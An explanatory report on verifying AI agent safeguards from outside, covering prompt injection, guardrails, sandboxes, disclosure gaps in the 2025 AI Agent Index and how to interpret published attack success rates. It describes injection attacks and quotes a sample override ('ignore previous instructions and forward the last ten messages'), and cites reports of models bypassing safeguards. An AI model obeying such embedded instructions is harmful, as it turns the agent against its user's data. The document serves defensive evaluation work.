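# Verifying the Claimed Safeguards of AI Agents from Outside

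## What an agent safeguard is and what counts as verifying it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a company database, with limited human involvement. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run commands, browser assistants that fill in forms, and office programs that answer customers' emails. An agent that misunderstands a question about a payment may send the money, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep an agent from doing harm or to keep an attacker from turning it against its user. They also tell customers, governments and the public that these safeguards work.

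*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It distinguishes verification from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. Verification therefore needs a claim precise enough to be true or false and evidence that the checker has reason to trust.

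### The agent and the model inside it

The US standards institute NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts: model, harness, tools and environment.

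Take an employee who asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads each photo and works out the amount. The harness holds the instructions and limits that the model operates under, for instance a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. The tools include the expense software, without which the model could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is the place where the agent runs, perhaps a laptop inside the company network, and it determines which files and systems the agent can reach. (Some writers use "harness" more widely. In United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) the word covers all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself.)

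A test of the model alone leaves most of this out. VentureBeat reported an example from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the developer's published report on tests and safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, an attack on the model failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical screen interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Both rates were measured without added safeguards. Someone who had seen only the coding result would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the screen-operating agent was.

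Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating one component, tested in isolation, as if it could stand for the whole system. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues found few evaluations that tested the agent rather than the model inside it. They warn that regulators and buyers may take false assurance from documents about the model. Often no single company controls all the parts of an agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which the Index covers, run only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's business customers configure which actions need approval but cannot inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way the agents will be used.

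### Prompt injection

Many claims about agent safeguards concern prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page, make it act against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching a user's inbox. One email contains a command to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and a vulnerable model might comply.

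*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and outside data in one combined input. An attacker who controls some of the data can therefore write text that works as an instruction. CAISI calls this agent hijacking and notes that older software has the same problem when it fails to separate commands from data.

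An agent can also cause problems without an attacker. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to NIST's request, describes an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Developers can also train the model itself to act safely. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise the patterns of an injection, so the model should treat the email about forwarding ten messages as suspicious and carry on with the search. It also trains Claude on ambiguous situations, reinforcing the choice to pause and ask. Such training makes bad actions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

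A guardrail inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives the example of a user who asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, why last month's electric bill was so high. Gemini searches the user's email, where a fake promotional message hides instructions to send private details to an outside link. One guardrail scans the message for injected instructions before it reaches the part of the system that plans Gemini's actions. Another is a fixed rule that restricts which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Google says it has this rule because no detector catches every injection.

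Permission and approval steps let a person decide whether an agent may take an action. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. The protection depends on how carefully the person reviews what they approve. Anthropic notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding agent can instead present the whole plan for approval at the start.

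A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. By default, Gemini downloads the old electric bills and runs a script on them in an isolated virtual machine in Google's cloud, so a faulty script should not be able to damage files on the user's laptop. Gemini still reads the fake promotional email inside the sandbox, which offers no protection against it.

Monitoring means recording or watching what an agent does so that someone can notice trouble and step in. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) cites one source as saying that banks that run their own agents have to log the systems each agent has entered, the steps it carried out there and any human sign-off.

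Some of these measures are much easier for an outsider to check than others. A customer can test an approval step in a minute by asking the agent to send an invitation and seeing whether it stops. But they have no comparable way to find out whether anyone at the developer looks at the monitoring alerts.

### Five strengths of evidence

The weakest support for a claim is a bare assertion, where the developer states that protections exist without giving any further detail. HubSpot's account of Breeze comes close to this. Staufer and colleagues found that it mentions penetration testing, a commissioned attempt to break in, but gives neither the method nor the results.

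A developer's own figure is better because it can be shown to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no injections against browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. But this figure rests on Anthropic's account of its own testing. Anthropic writes that each company tests its agents by its own methods and that "none are independently verified".

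In an independent test, someone other than the developer attacks the system. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in red-teaming, or testing a system by deliberately attacking it. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Independence varies in degree, though. Gray Swan, a security firm, hosted the contest, and several of the AI developers were partners in publishing the analysis.

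When anyone can repeat a test, readers don't have to trust the tester. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich, is open to all, and CAISI has published its own improved version. Safety claims are usually harder to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the materials outsiders would need to evaluate each main type of claim, and says that reproducibility failures are worst for the claims with the greatest consequences. Developers can prepare for public tests, however, so a good score on last year's attacks is weak evidence about new ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety results should stay provisional until other teams have tried hard to break them.

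A proof establishes, without sampling attacks, that a formal statement follows from its assumptions in every case the statement covers. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking AI-produced research, separates the claim an author makes in words from the formal object that a tool checks. The tool checks the formal object reliably, but no tool confirms that this object matches the words. Suppose a developer proves that its link rule never lets an agent open an address outside an approved list, then announces that the agent cannot leak data. Even if the proof is correct, the announcement may be false, since the agent could leak data through an address on the list. A buyer might well learn more from an independent test of the whole product than from a proof about one rule.

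### Five kinds of outsider

A checker's access to this evidence depends on who they are. The public can read what a developer chooses to publish. A customer can also see its own settings and any activity records the product provides. A large customer may be able to ask for more before signing a contract.

A researcher with a user account can attack the product and report which attacks succeed. When an attack fails, the researcher often cannot tell which safeguard stopped it, or whether the model just behaved differently on that run. The researcher also cannot test systems that a developer uses only internally.

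A contracted evaluator is an organisation to which a developer grants, under an agreement, access that ordinary users lack. Brundage and colleagues write that these agreements are usually drawn up case by case, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose a stricter form, the audit, in which independent experts use non-public evidence to check a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, at one of several levels of assurance.

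The law may entitle a regulator to information that a company would not volunteer. Brundage and colleagues propose giving some regulators full audit reports and the public a summary or a redacted version. A regulator might then know that a claim is well founded but not be free to show anyone why.

### "Our agent blocks 99% of prompt injections"

Suppose a developer makes this announcement. Nobody has a list of all possible prompt injections, so the figure can only describe attacks that somebody tried. An outsider would need at least the following facts to check the figure.

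1. The product version. Developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The checker also has to know whether "our agent" means the whole product or just the model.
2. The settings. A figure that the developer measured with approval required for every outgoing email does not carry over to a customer who has chosen "always allow".
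3. The active safeguards. Anthropic attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use with an adaptive attacker, one that adjusts its attacks to the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. "With safeguards on" could have meant either of the last two.
4. The attacks. When CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Sheer quantity proves little. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection and then tried unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks already known to be weak spots.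 At worst, the model with the bigger collection fell on 47.5% of them and the other on 27.5%. The researchers suspect that many of the thousands were the same few tricks in new wording.
5. The number of attempts. CAISI raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57% to 80% by trying each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time.
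6. The definition of success. AgentDojo counts a hijack when the agent completes the attacker's task. Another tester might count the first wrong step. "Blocked" is ambiguous too: Help Net Security describes a filter called PromptGuard that throws out any document it flags, and under one attack the agent behind it finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.
7. Who ran the test, including who picked the attacks and whether the tester was free to publish a bad result.

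For Opus 5, The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general injection test from Gray Swan, alongside the zero for browser agents. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things.

A checkable version of the invented claim might read: "In March an outside firm tested version 3.1 of our browser agent at default settings with both input filters on. The firm made 2,000 attempts, 20 on each of 100 tasks, using attacks written for that configuration. The agent completed the attacker's task in 1% of attempts and the user's task in 90%." In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) asks that a reader be able to identify a claim's subject, scope, threat, threshold, evidence and consequence for a decision. The new version is much better than the original but still falls short of this standard, because it doesn't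 state what rate would have led the developer to hold the product back.

A developer that publishes none of this may still have a strong safeguard. It may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed description of a filter can help people get around it. Staufer and colleagues mark a field "None found" when they find no public information, and reserve "None" for confirmed absence. Samadi gives a document little or no credit for what it does not report, but that score rates the document, not the safety of the model. Without proof, the claim is unverified. The true rate behind the invented 99% could be higher or much lower, and an outsider without the facts above cannot tell which.

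## What developers publish about their agents' safeguards

An outsider can most easily look for such facts in the developer's own documentation. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of what developers disclose about their agents. It showed that developers disclosed plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues cut the number of agents from 67 to 30 and looked at each in more depth.

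### How the researchers built the Index

Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidate agents to 30. To qualify, an agent had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle loosely worded tasks. The public had to be able to use it without programming skills. It also needed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. These rules exclude agents that companies use only internally and specialised ones such as legal analysis tools. The final 30 include 12 chat applications with tools (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

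The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, 1,350 in all, on topics from pricing to sandboxing. One person handled each field for all 30 agents to keep the judgements consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They used only public information and correspondence with developers, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They opened accounts to look at the interfaces but tested nothing, so if a developer's website describes a sandbox, the entry repeats that description without any check that the sandbox works.

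An evaluation of the underlying model alone generally did not count as an evaluation of the agent. This is the right rule for judging the product, though it makes companies that build on someone else's model look worse than a simple count of system cards would.

In December the researchers sent each company its draft entries and gave it about four weeks to correct them. By publication 23% had replied in some form, and only 4 of 30 had sent substantive comments. For most of the agents, a blank therefore means only that the researchers' own search found nothing.

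### Where the blanks are

The search turned up nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents, and 135 of those (56%) had no public information. Some of the eight are much emptier than others:

| Safety field | Agents with no information found (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or other scheme for reporting flaws | 8 |
| Guardrails | 9 |
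| Benchmark performance | 15 |
| Sandboxing | 17 |
| Types of risk evaluated | 19 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
| Third-party testing | 22 |
| Known incidents | 22 |

(The rows add up to 133, two short of the headline figure. The difference is too small to matter.)

Developers say that a safeguard exists far more often than they show how well it works. They describe guardrails of some kind for 21 of the 30 agents. But they disclose no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no third-party testing information for 23. The last two counts are slightly higher than those in the table, perhaps because an entry can mention a test without giving a result.

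Staufer and colleagues name only three agents with documented third-party testing: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no third-party testing information for another 23, which leaves four of the 30 agents in neither group. Claude Code is probably one of the four, since its entry cites an outside red-teaming benchmark that Anthropic reported for a model. Because the status of these four is unclear, three is a safer count of agents with documented testing than seven.

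Enterprise platforms have the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. A University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, instead lists browser agents first, at 64%. The error comes from a caption in the first version of the paper by Staufer and colleagues, which gave browser agents 67 blanks out of 104 fields. The caption swapped the browser and enterprise labels, because at eight fields per agent, the 13 enterprise agents have 104 fields and the five browser agents have only 40.

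Outside the eight safety fields, the researchers looked for controls that a user can operate. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four others that run autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n). Twelve agents offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Some coding agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Where the documentation doesn't cover these controls, a customer can check for them in the product.

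### System cards for models and for agents

The developers of seven of the 30 agents publish system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Most of these cards describe the model, but Staufer and colleagues count four that are specific to an agent: those for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents have what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only these four.

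The count of four may be too high. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues describe it as one of only two systems with a dedicated card, along with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index home page lists 30 agents, including Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise, but none named Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Claude Code's entry shows that the line between model and agent can be blurred. It is the only one of the 30 with information in all eight safety fields, and Staufer and colleagues print it in full as a sample. The entry describes several safeguards that belong to the product. By default, Claude Code can only read files and needs the user's approval to edit them or run commands. An optional sandbox isolates the commands it runs, and the agent can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders.

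However, the entry refers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent, for the risks evaluated, the internal safety results, the third-party testing and the benchmarks. The card has a section on the misuse of agents and reports a red-teaming benchmark for tool use. This agent is the best documented in the Index, and its safeguards are well described publicly, but the entry cites no test of the approval step or the folder restriction, and so no published measurement of how often they fail.

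### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent from each category more closely. They rate autonomy by the user's role, on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

ChatGPT Agent operates at levels 2 to 4. It works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a virtual browser and a sandboxed terminal that has limited network access. It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. OpenAI's system card for the agent covers subjects including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), hallucinations, cyber capabilities and autonomy. It is the only agent in the Index that signs its web requests, which lets websites confirm where they came from. Its design still has a weakness, because the same chat window handles harmless questions and real purchases, and users may not realise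 which requests will trigger an action in the outside world.

Perplexity's browser agent Comet operates at levels 4 and 5. Once a user gives it a task, it proceeds without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has. The researchers found no safety evaluation, third-party testing, benchmark results or sandbox for Comet. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but it has not published results for Comet, so readers can't tell how well the defences work in the product.

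Comet has the highest autonomy in the Index, but there is very little published evidence about its safeguards. Much of what the public knows about them comes from security researchers who broke them. In 2025, researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and that an attack using a web address could extract data from services the user had connected.

HubSpot's Breeze is an enterprise platform where businesses create agents by filling in templates. The platform works at levels 1 to 3 while a business is creating an agent, but the finished agent can run at level 5, started by an event such as a database change. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. Breeze agents mostly act on a company's internal databases and customer records, which limits the damage they can do outside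 the company. Besides the penetration test, which PacketLabs carried out, HubSpot names PurpleLlama, a protective layer for the model, and lists general security and privacy compliance, including SOC 2. Customers cannot learn from any of this how often a hostile email would get an agent to change the wrong record.

### Who answers for the whole agent

The three cases differ partly because the companies control different things. OpenAI makes both the model and the software around it, and can see how people use the agent, so it can test the combination. Most developers in the Index can't do this because they build on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and their customers choose the tools, the permissions and the events that start the agent.

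Suppose a retailer uses such a platform to build an agent that reads incoming complaints and updates customer records. The model's maker publishes a system card that reports a good score on prompt injection, and the platform's owner documents its approval settings. The retailer, which receives hundreds of complaints a day, turns approval off. A complaint with hidden instructions then leads the agent to change another customer's delivery address. Both documents may be correct, but neither describes the agent that failed, because that agent didn't exist until the retailer configured it.

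Staufer and colleagues say that no single organisation bears clear responsibility in an arrangement like this, and they recommend evaluations that cover the tools an agent actually uses. They see one advantage in the reliance on three families of models, which is that evaluators can concentrate on a small number of models. But if one of these models becomes less safe, every agent that depends on it may be affected at once. Even a thorough evaluation of GPT would not have given the retailer any information about its decision to turn approval off.

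### The charge of safety washing

Leon Staufer, the paper's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge text that developers share much more about capabilities than about safety, which suggests "a weaker form of safety washing". In the paper, this phrase means that developers publish high-level safety and ethics frameworks but selectively disclose the evidence needed to assess the risk.

For 15 of the 30 agents, the researchers found a reference to a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. They found internal safety results for only 5. A buyer who reads only the framework could easily place too much confidence in an agent's safeguards.

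The contrast between what developers publish about capabilities and about safety is less striking than it sounds, because only 9 of the 30 agents have published capability benchmarks. Most developers publish no quantitative results for either. They do describe features at length, but a feature list on a product page is advertising and a poor comparison for a safety test.

The word "washing" also suggests a motive, which the Index can't establish. The Cambridge text goes further and says that developers are "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. Some probably are, but others may have no evidence to withhold because they never ran the tests. Outsiders can't distinguish between the two cases, and the second would be worse for a customer.

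### What a blank entry can mean

A developer with a blank entry may have published results that the researchers didn't find, since they searched only English and Mandarin documents. They found a safety framework for just one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, but they note that the others may follow one that hasn't been published.

The Index contains some evidence of how often such a search misses things. The February version of Staufer and colleagues' paper lists five agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, and the Cambridge text repeats that number. The June conference version lists eight, adding Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow's agents. The field covers only incidents in 2025, so the additions can't be new events. The researchers either searched again and found more, or counted more kinds of event. Either way, three agents that had seemed to have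 no incidents turned out to have them.

A blank in the incident field may mean only that the agent has never had an incident, whereas a blank in any other safety field means that the reader lacks useful information. Staufer and colleagues include the incident field's 22 blanks in their total. Without that field, roughly 110 of the remaining 210 entries are blank, which is still slightly more than half, so the main finding holds.

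A full entry also doesn't mean that a product is safe. Claude Code has all eight fields filled, but its incident field describes a cyber espionage campaign that attackers ran with AI. Agents from large companies also attract more security researchers, who find more flaws. For Manus, the researchers found information on only one of the eight fields, apparently the incident field, since Manus is on the list of agents with incidents. It is fair to conclude that Manus's developer tells the public almost nothing about its safeguards, but the Index doesn't show whether those safeguards are weaker than Claude Code's.

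The Index entries are also getting old. The attack rates in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 date from after the Index's cutoff. Those cards cover models rather than products, but they contain the kind of figure that was missing for most of the 30 products. Anyone using an Index entry to judge a product today should check the developer's current documents first.

### Transparency about the underlying models

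Companies that build agents on someone else's model depend on what the model's maker discloses, and model makers seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as training data, risks and the monitoring of models in use. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

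Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers revised their indicators for 2025, making several harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The average for the other nine companies works out at about 49, more than eight points above the overall figure.

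Still, seven of the nine returning companies scored lower than the year before. The share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This is a clearer sign of declining openness because it doesn't depend on the scoring.

IBM did best by a long way, with 95 points, the highest score in the index's three editions. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it. Yet IBM's watsonx is one of the four autonomous agents that Staufer and colleagues found had no documented way to stop them. The two indexes cover different things, so the results don't conflict, but a buyer who used the 95 to judge how well IBM documents its agents would have been misled on a fairly basic point.

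## Whether a published safety figure can be checked

A developer that publishes an attack success rate tells the public more than most developers in the AI Agent Index do, but outsiders may still be unable to check the number. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers, using only the information released alongside each claim. On a six-field rubric for reproducibility, 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable.

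Ambiguous wording was a common reason for failure, and a more recent announcement shows the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one model, with stricter safeguards against misuse in Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. "As robust" could mean that the same share of attacks fails or that a skilled attacker needs just as long to get through, and each meaning requires a different test.

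Other claims could not be checked because the developer had not fully specified how the test was run. For example, a reader can't repeat an attack test without knowing how many tries the attacker had. In a third group of cases, the reader lacked access to the test environment, which for an agent might be a simulated company inbox with its tools and planted emails.

Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and 21% is a rough figure. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The uncertainty is larger than that because claims from the same document tend to share the same faults. The claims cover performance and reliability as well as safety, so the share for safeguards alone could be quite different.

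Safety claims seem to be worse supported than others. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on the Hugging Face platform and 24 reports from HELM, a public evaluation project. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support. For safety claims, the figures were 26.3% and 28.1%. The ratings measure how well the evidence backs a claim, which is an easier standard than whether an outsider could rerun the test, yet most safety claims still fell short of it. The study doesn't focus on agents.

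### The prompt injection figures

Prompt injection is a good test case because developers publish rates for it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's general test, improving on 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that prompt injection showed the largest gains in its agent safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the finished product may do better than the model did.

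OpenAI reports separate figures for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that a direct attack is a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions, while an indirect attack reaches the model through a tool. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Someone checking whether a hostile email can hijack an agent needs the indirect figure, which for Sol is about 75 times the direct one. OpenAI has since released newer models, starting with GPT-6 Astra in September.

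The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan rather than Google. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the firm's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 indicators. Across 15 indirect attacks, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest chances of compromise, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

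The table sets these figures beside two older ones from Anthropic. "Not established" means that the accounts cited here do not settle the point, though the full system card or test report may.

| Model and setting | Reported success rate | Source of attacks | Attempts | Adaptive? | Safeguards on | Needed for an exact rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 1.4% of attacks | Anthropic's internal attacker | 100 per environment | Yes | Improved set | Anthropic's attacker and environments |
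| Claude Opus 4.6, screen operation | 57.1% by the last attempt | Not established | 200 | Not established | Yes | The attacks and the test setup |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 0% across 129 scenarios | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | The 129 scenarios and their attacks |
| Claude Opus 5, general test | 2.0% | Gray Swan | 15 | Not established | Not established | Gray Swan's attacks |
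| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 3.77% of attacks | OpenAI's tests | Not established | Not established | Not established | OpenAI's attacks and environments |
| Gemini 4 Argon, indirect | 2.3% | Gray Swan | 15 | Not established | Not established | Gray Swan's attacks |

An outsider with an account can attack any of these products that is on sale, but can't reproduce the published figure without the tester's materials. This applies to Gray Swan's figures too, though there is some reason to trust Gray Swan as a tester. It says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. It developed 12 new tests jointly with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

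The table also can't be used to rank the models. UA.News puts the Gemini models first and the Claude models close behind, even though Opus 5's 2.0% looks slightly better than Argon's 2.3%. Either Gray Swan changed its test between the two results or the later comparison left out Opus 5.

### From one attempt to many

Some of these rates are for single attacks and others are for a series of attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% rate over 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, the 63% already mentioned.

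On the same assumption, an attacker facing Sol's 3.77% rate would have an even chance of succeeding after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100. At the direct rate of 0.05%, 100 attempts would succeed only about 5% of the time. These results don't predict break-ins in production, because OpenAI's percentages measure attacks in its own test environments, as TechRepublic points out. Sol's 3.77% also isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, which is already a cumulative rate. Fifteen independent attempts at 3.77% would give a cumulative rate of about 44%.

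Safeguards can also look much better per attempt than they do against an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards cut the success rate per attack against Opus 4.5 by more than four fifths, but over 100 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would fall only from almost 100% to about 76%.

Real attempts are often not independent, however, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6 are clear evidence of this. Without safeguards, a single attempt against the screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% after about eight tries and practically 100% well before the 200th. In the actual test, it took 200 tries to reach 78.6%. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 tries was 57.1%, VentureBeat reports.

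The likely reason is that some test scenarios are much harder to break than others. If an attacker has a 20% single-attempt success rate across 100 scenarios, it could be that 20 scenarios break every time and the other 80 never do, so the attacker has still broken only 20 after 200 attempts at each. It could also be that every scenario has a 20% chance of breaking on each attempt, in which case the attacker has broken all 100 after 200 attempts. If a developer publishes only the single-attempt rate, readers can't tell which case applies.

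Anthropic's 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 doesn't show how many test environments had at least one successful attack. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the rate as a share of all attacks. It reports roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result. If the attacker used all its attempts every time, there were between 22 and 32 environments and 31 to 45 successful attacks. Those successes could all have come from a single vulnerable environment, which would be a flaw that Anthropic could find and fix. Or at least one attack could have succeeded in every environment, which would mean that a patient attacker nearly always succeeds. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by publishing the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded.

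The same test covered three other models, whose rates ranged from 12.0% to 13.8% without safeguards. The improved safeguards lowered them all to similar levels, with 2.0% for Sonnet 4, 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4% for Haiku 4.5. The consistent drop is decent evidence that the safeguards helped against this attacker, even though outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

### What zero successes can prove

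If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate *p* may still be above zero. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For large *n*, this probability is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. Any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on *p*.

The bound is about 2.3% for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios and 1.5% for the 200 failed attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. The true rates may be far lower. But the absence of successes in the browser scenarios can't by itself rule out a rate of 2.3%, which would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

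The bound shrinks slowly. A developer needs about 300 clean attempts to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. This is one reason a reported zero should always come with the number of attempts.

How the developer counts attempts also matters. If Anthropic's attacker made many attempts in each of the 129 scenarios, the result is more impressive, because every scenario survived repeated attack. The 2.3% would then apply to the share of similar scenarios that this attacker could break at all. With one attempt per scenario, it would apply only to the share the attacker could break on the first try.

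The formula also covers only attacks of the kind the tester tried, and adaptive attacks often do much better than fixed ones.

### Why attacks from one template are not independent

Automated tools can produce attacks in bulk by filling in a template. One template might be an email, supposedly from the IT department, that asks the agent to forward a file. The tool makes a hundred versions by changing the sender, the file and the address. If the model has learned to reject such requests, it will probably resist nearly all of them for the same reason. After the first few attacks fail, the tester learns very little from the rest.

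Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With *n* attacks in groups of *m* variants, the effective number of independent attacks is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 100 attacks, ten from each of ten templates, all of which failed:

- If *ρ* is 0, the test is worth 100 independent attacks and the upper bound is 3%.
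- If *ρ* is 0.5, it is worth about 18, and the bound rises to around 15%.
- If *ρ* is 1, it is worth only ten, and the bound is 26%.

This problem is harder to detect when every attack fails. If some attacks succeed, an analyst can estimate *ρ* by checking whether the successes cluster in a few templates. If none do, the analyst can judge the attacks' independence only by looking at how the tester made them. The developers with the best scores therefore have the most reason to describe how varied their attacks were.

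Repeating the same attack can turn up an occasional failure, because a model's output varies somewhat from run to run. But this is less informative than testing many attacks based on different ideas.

### Small differences and models that suspect a test

Even a well-documented figure needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes from different countries, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

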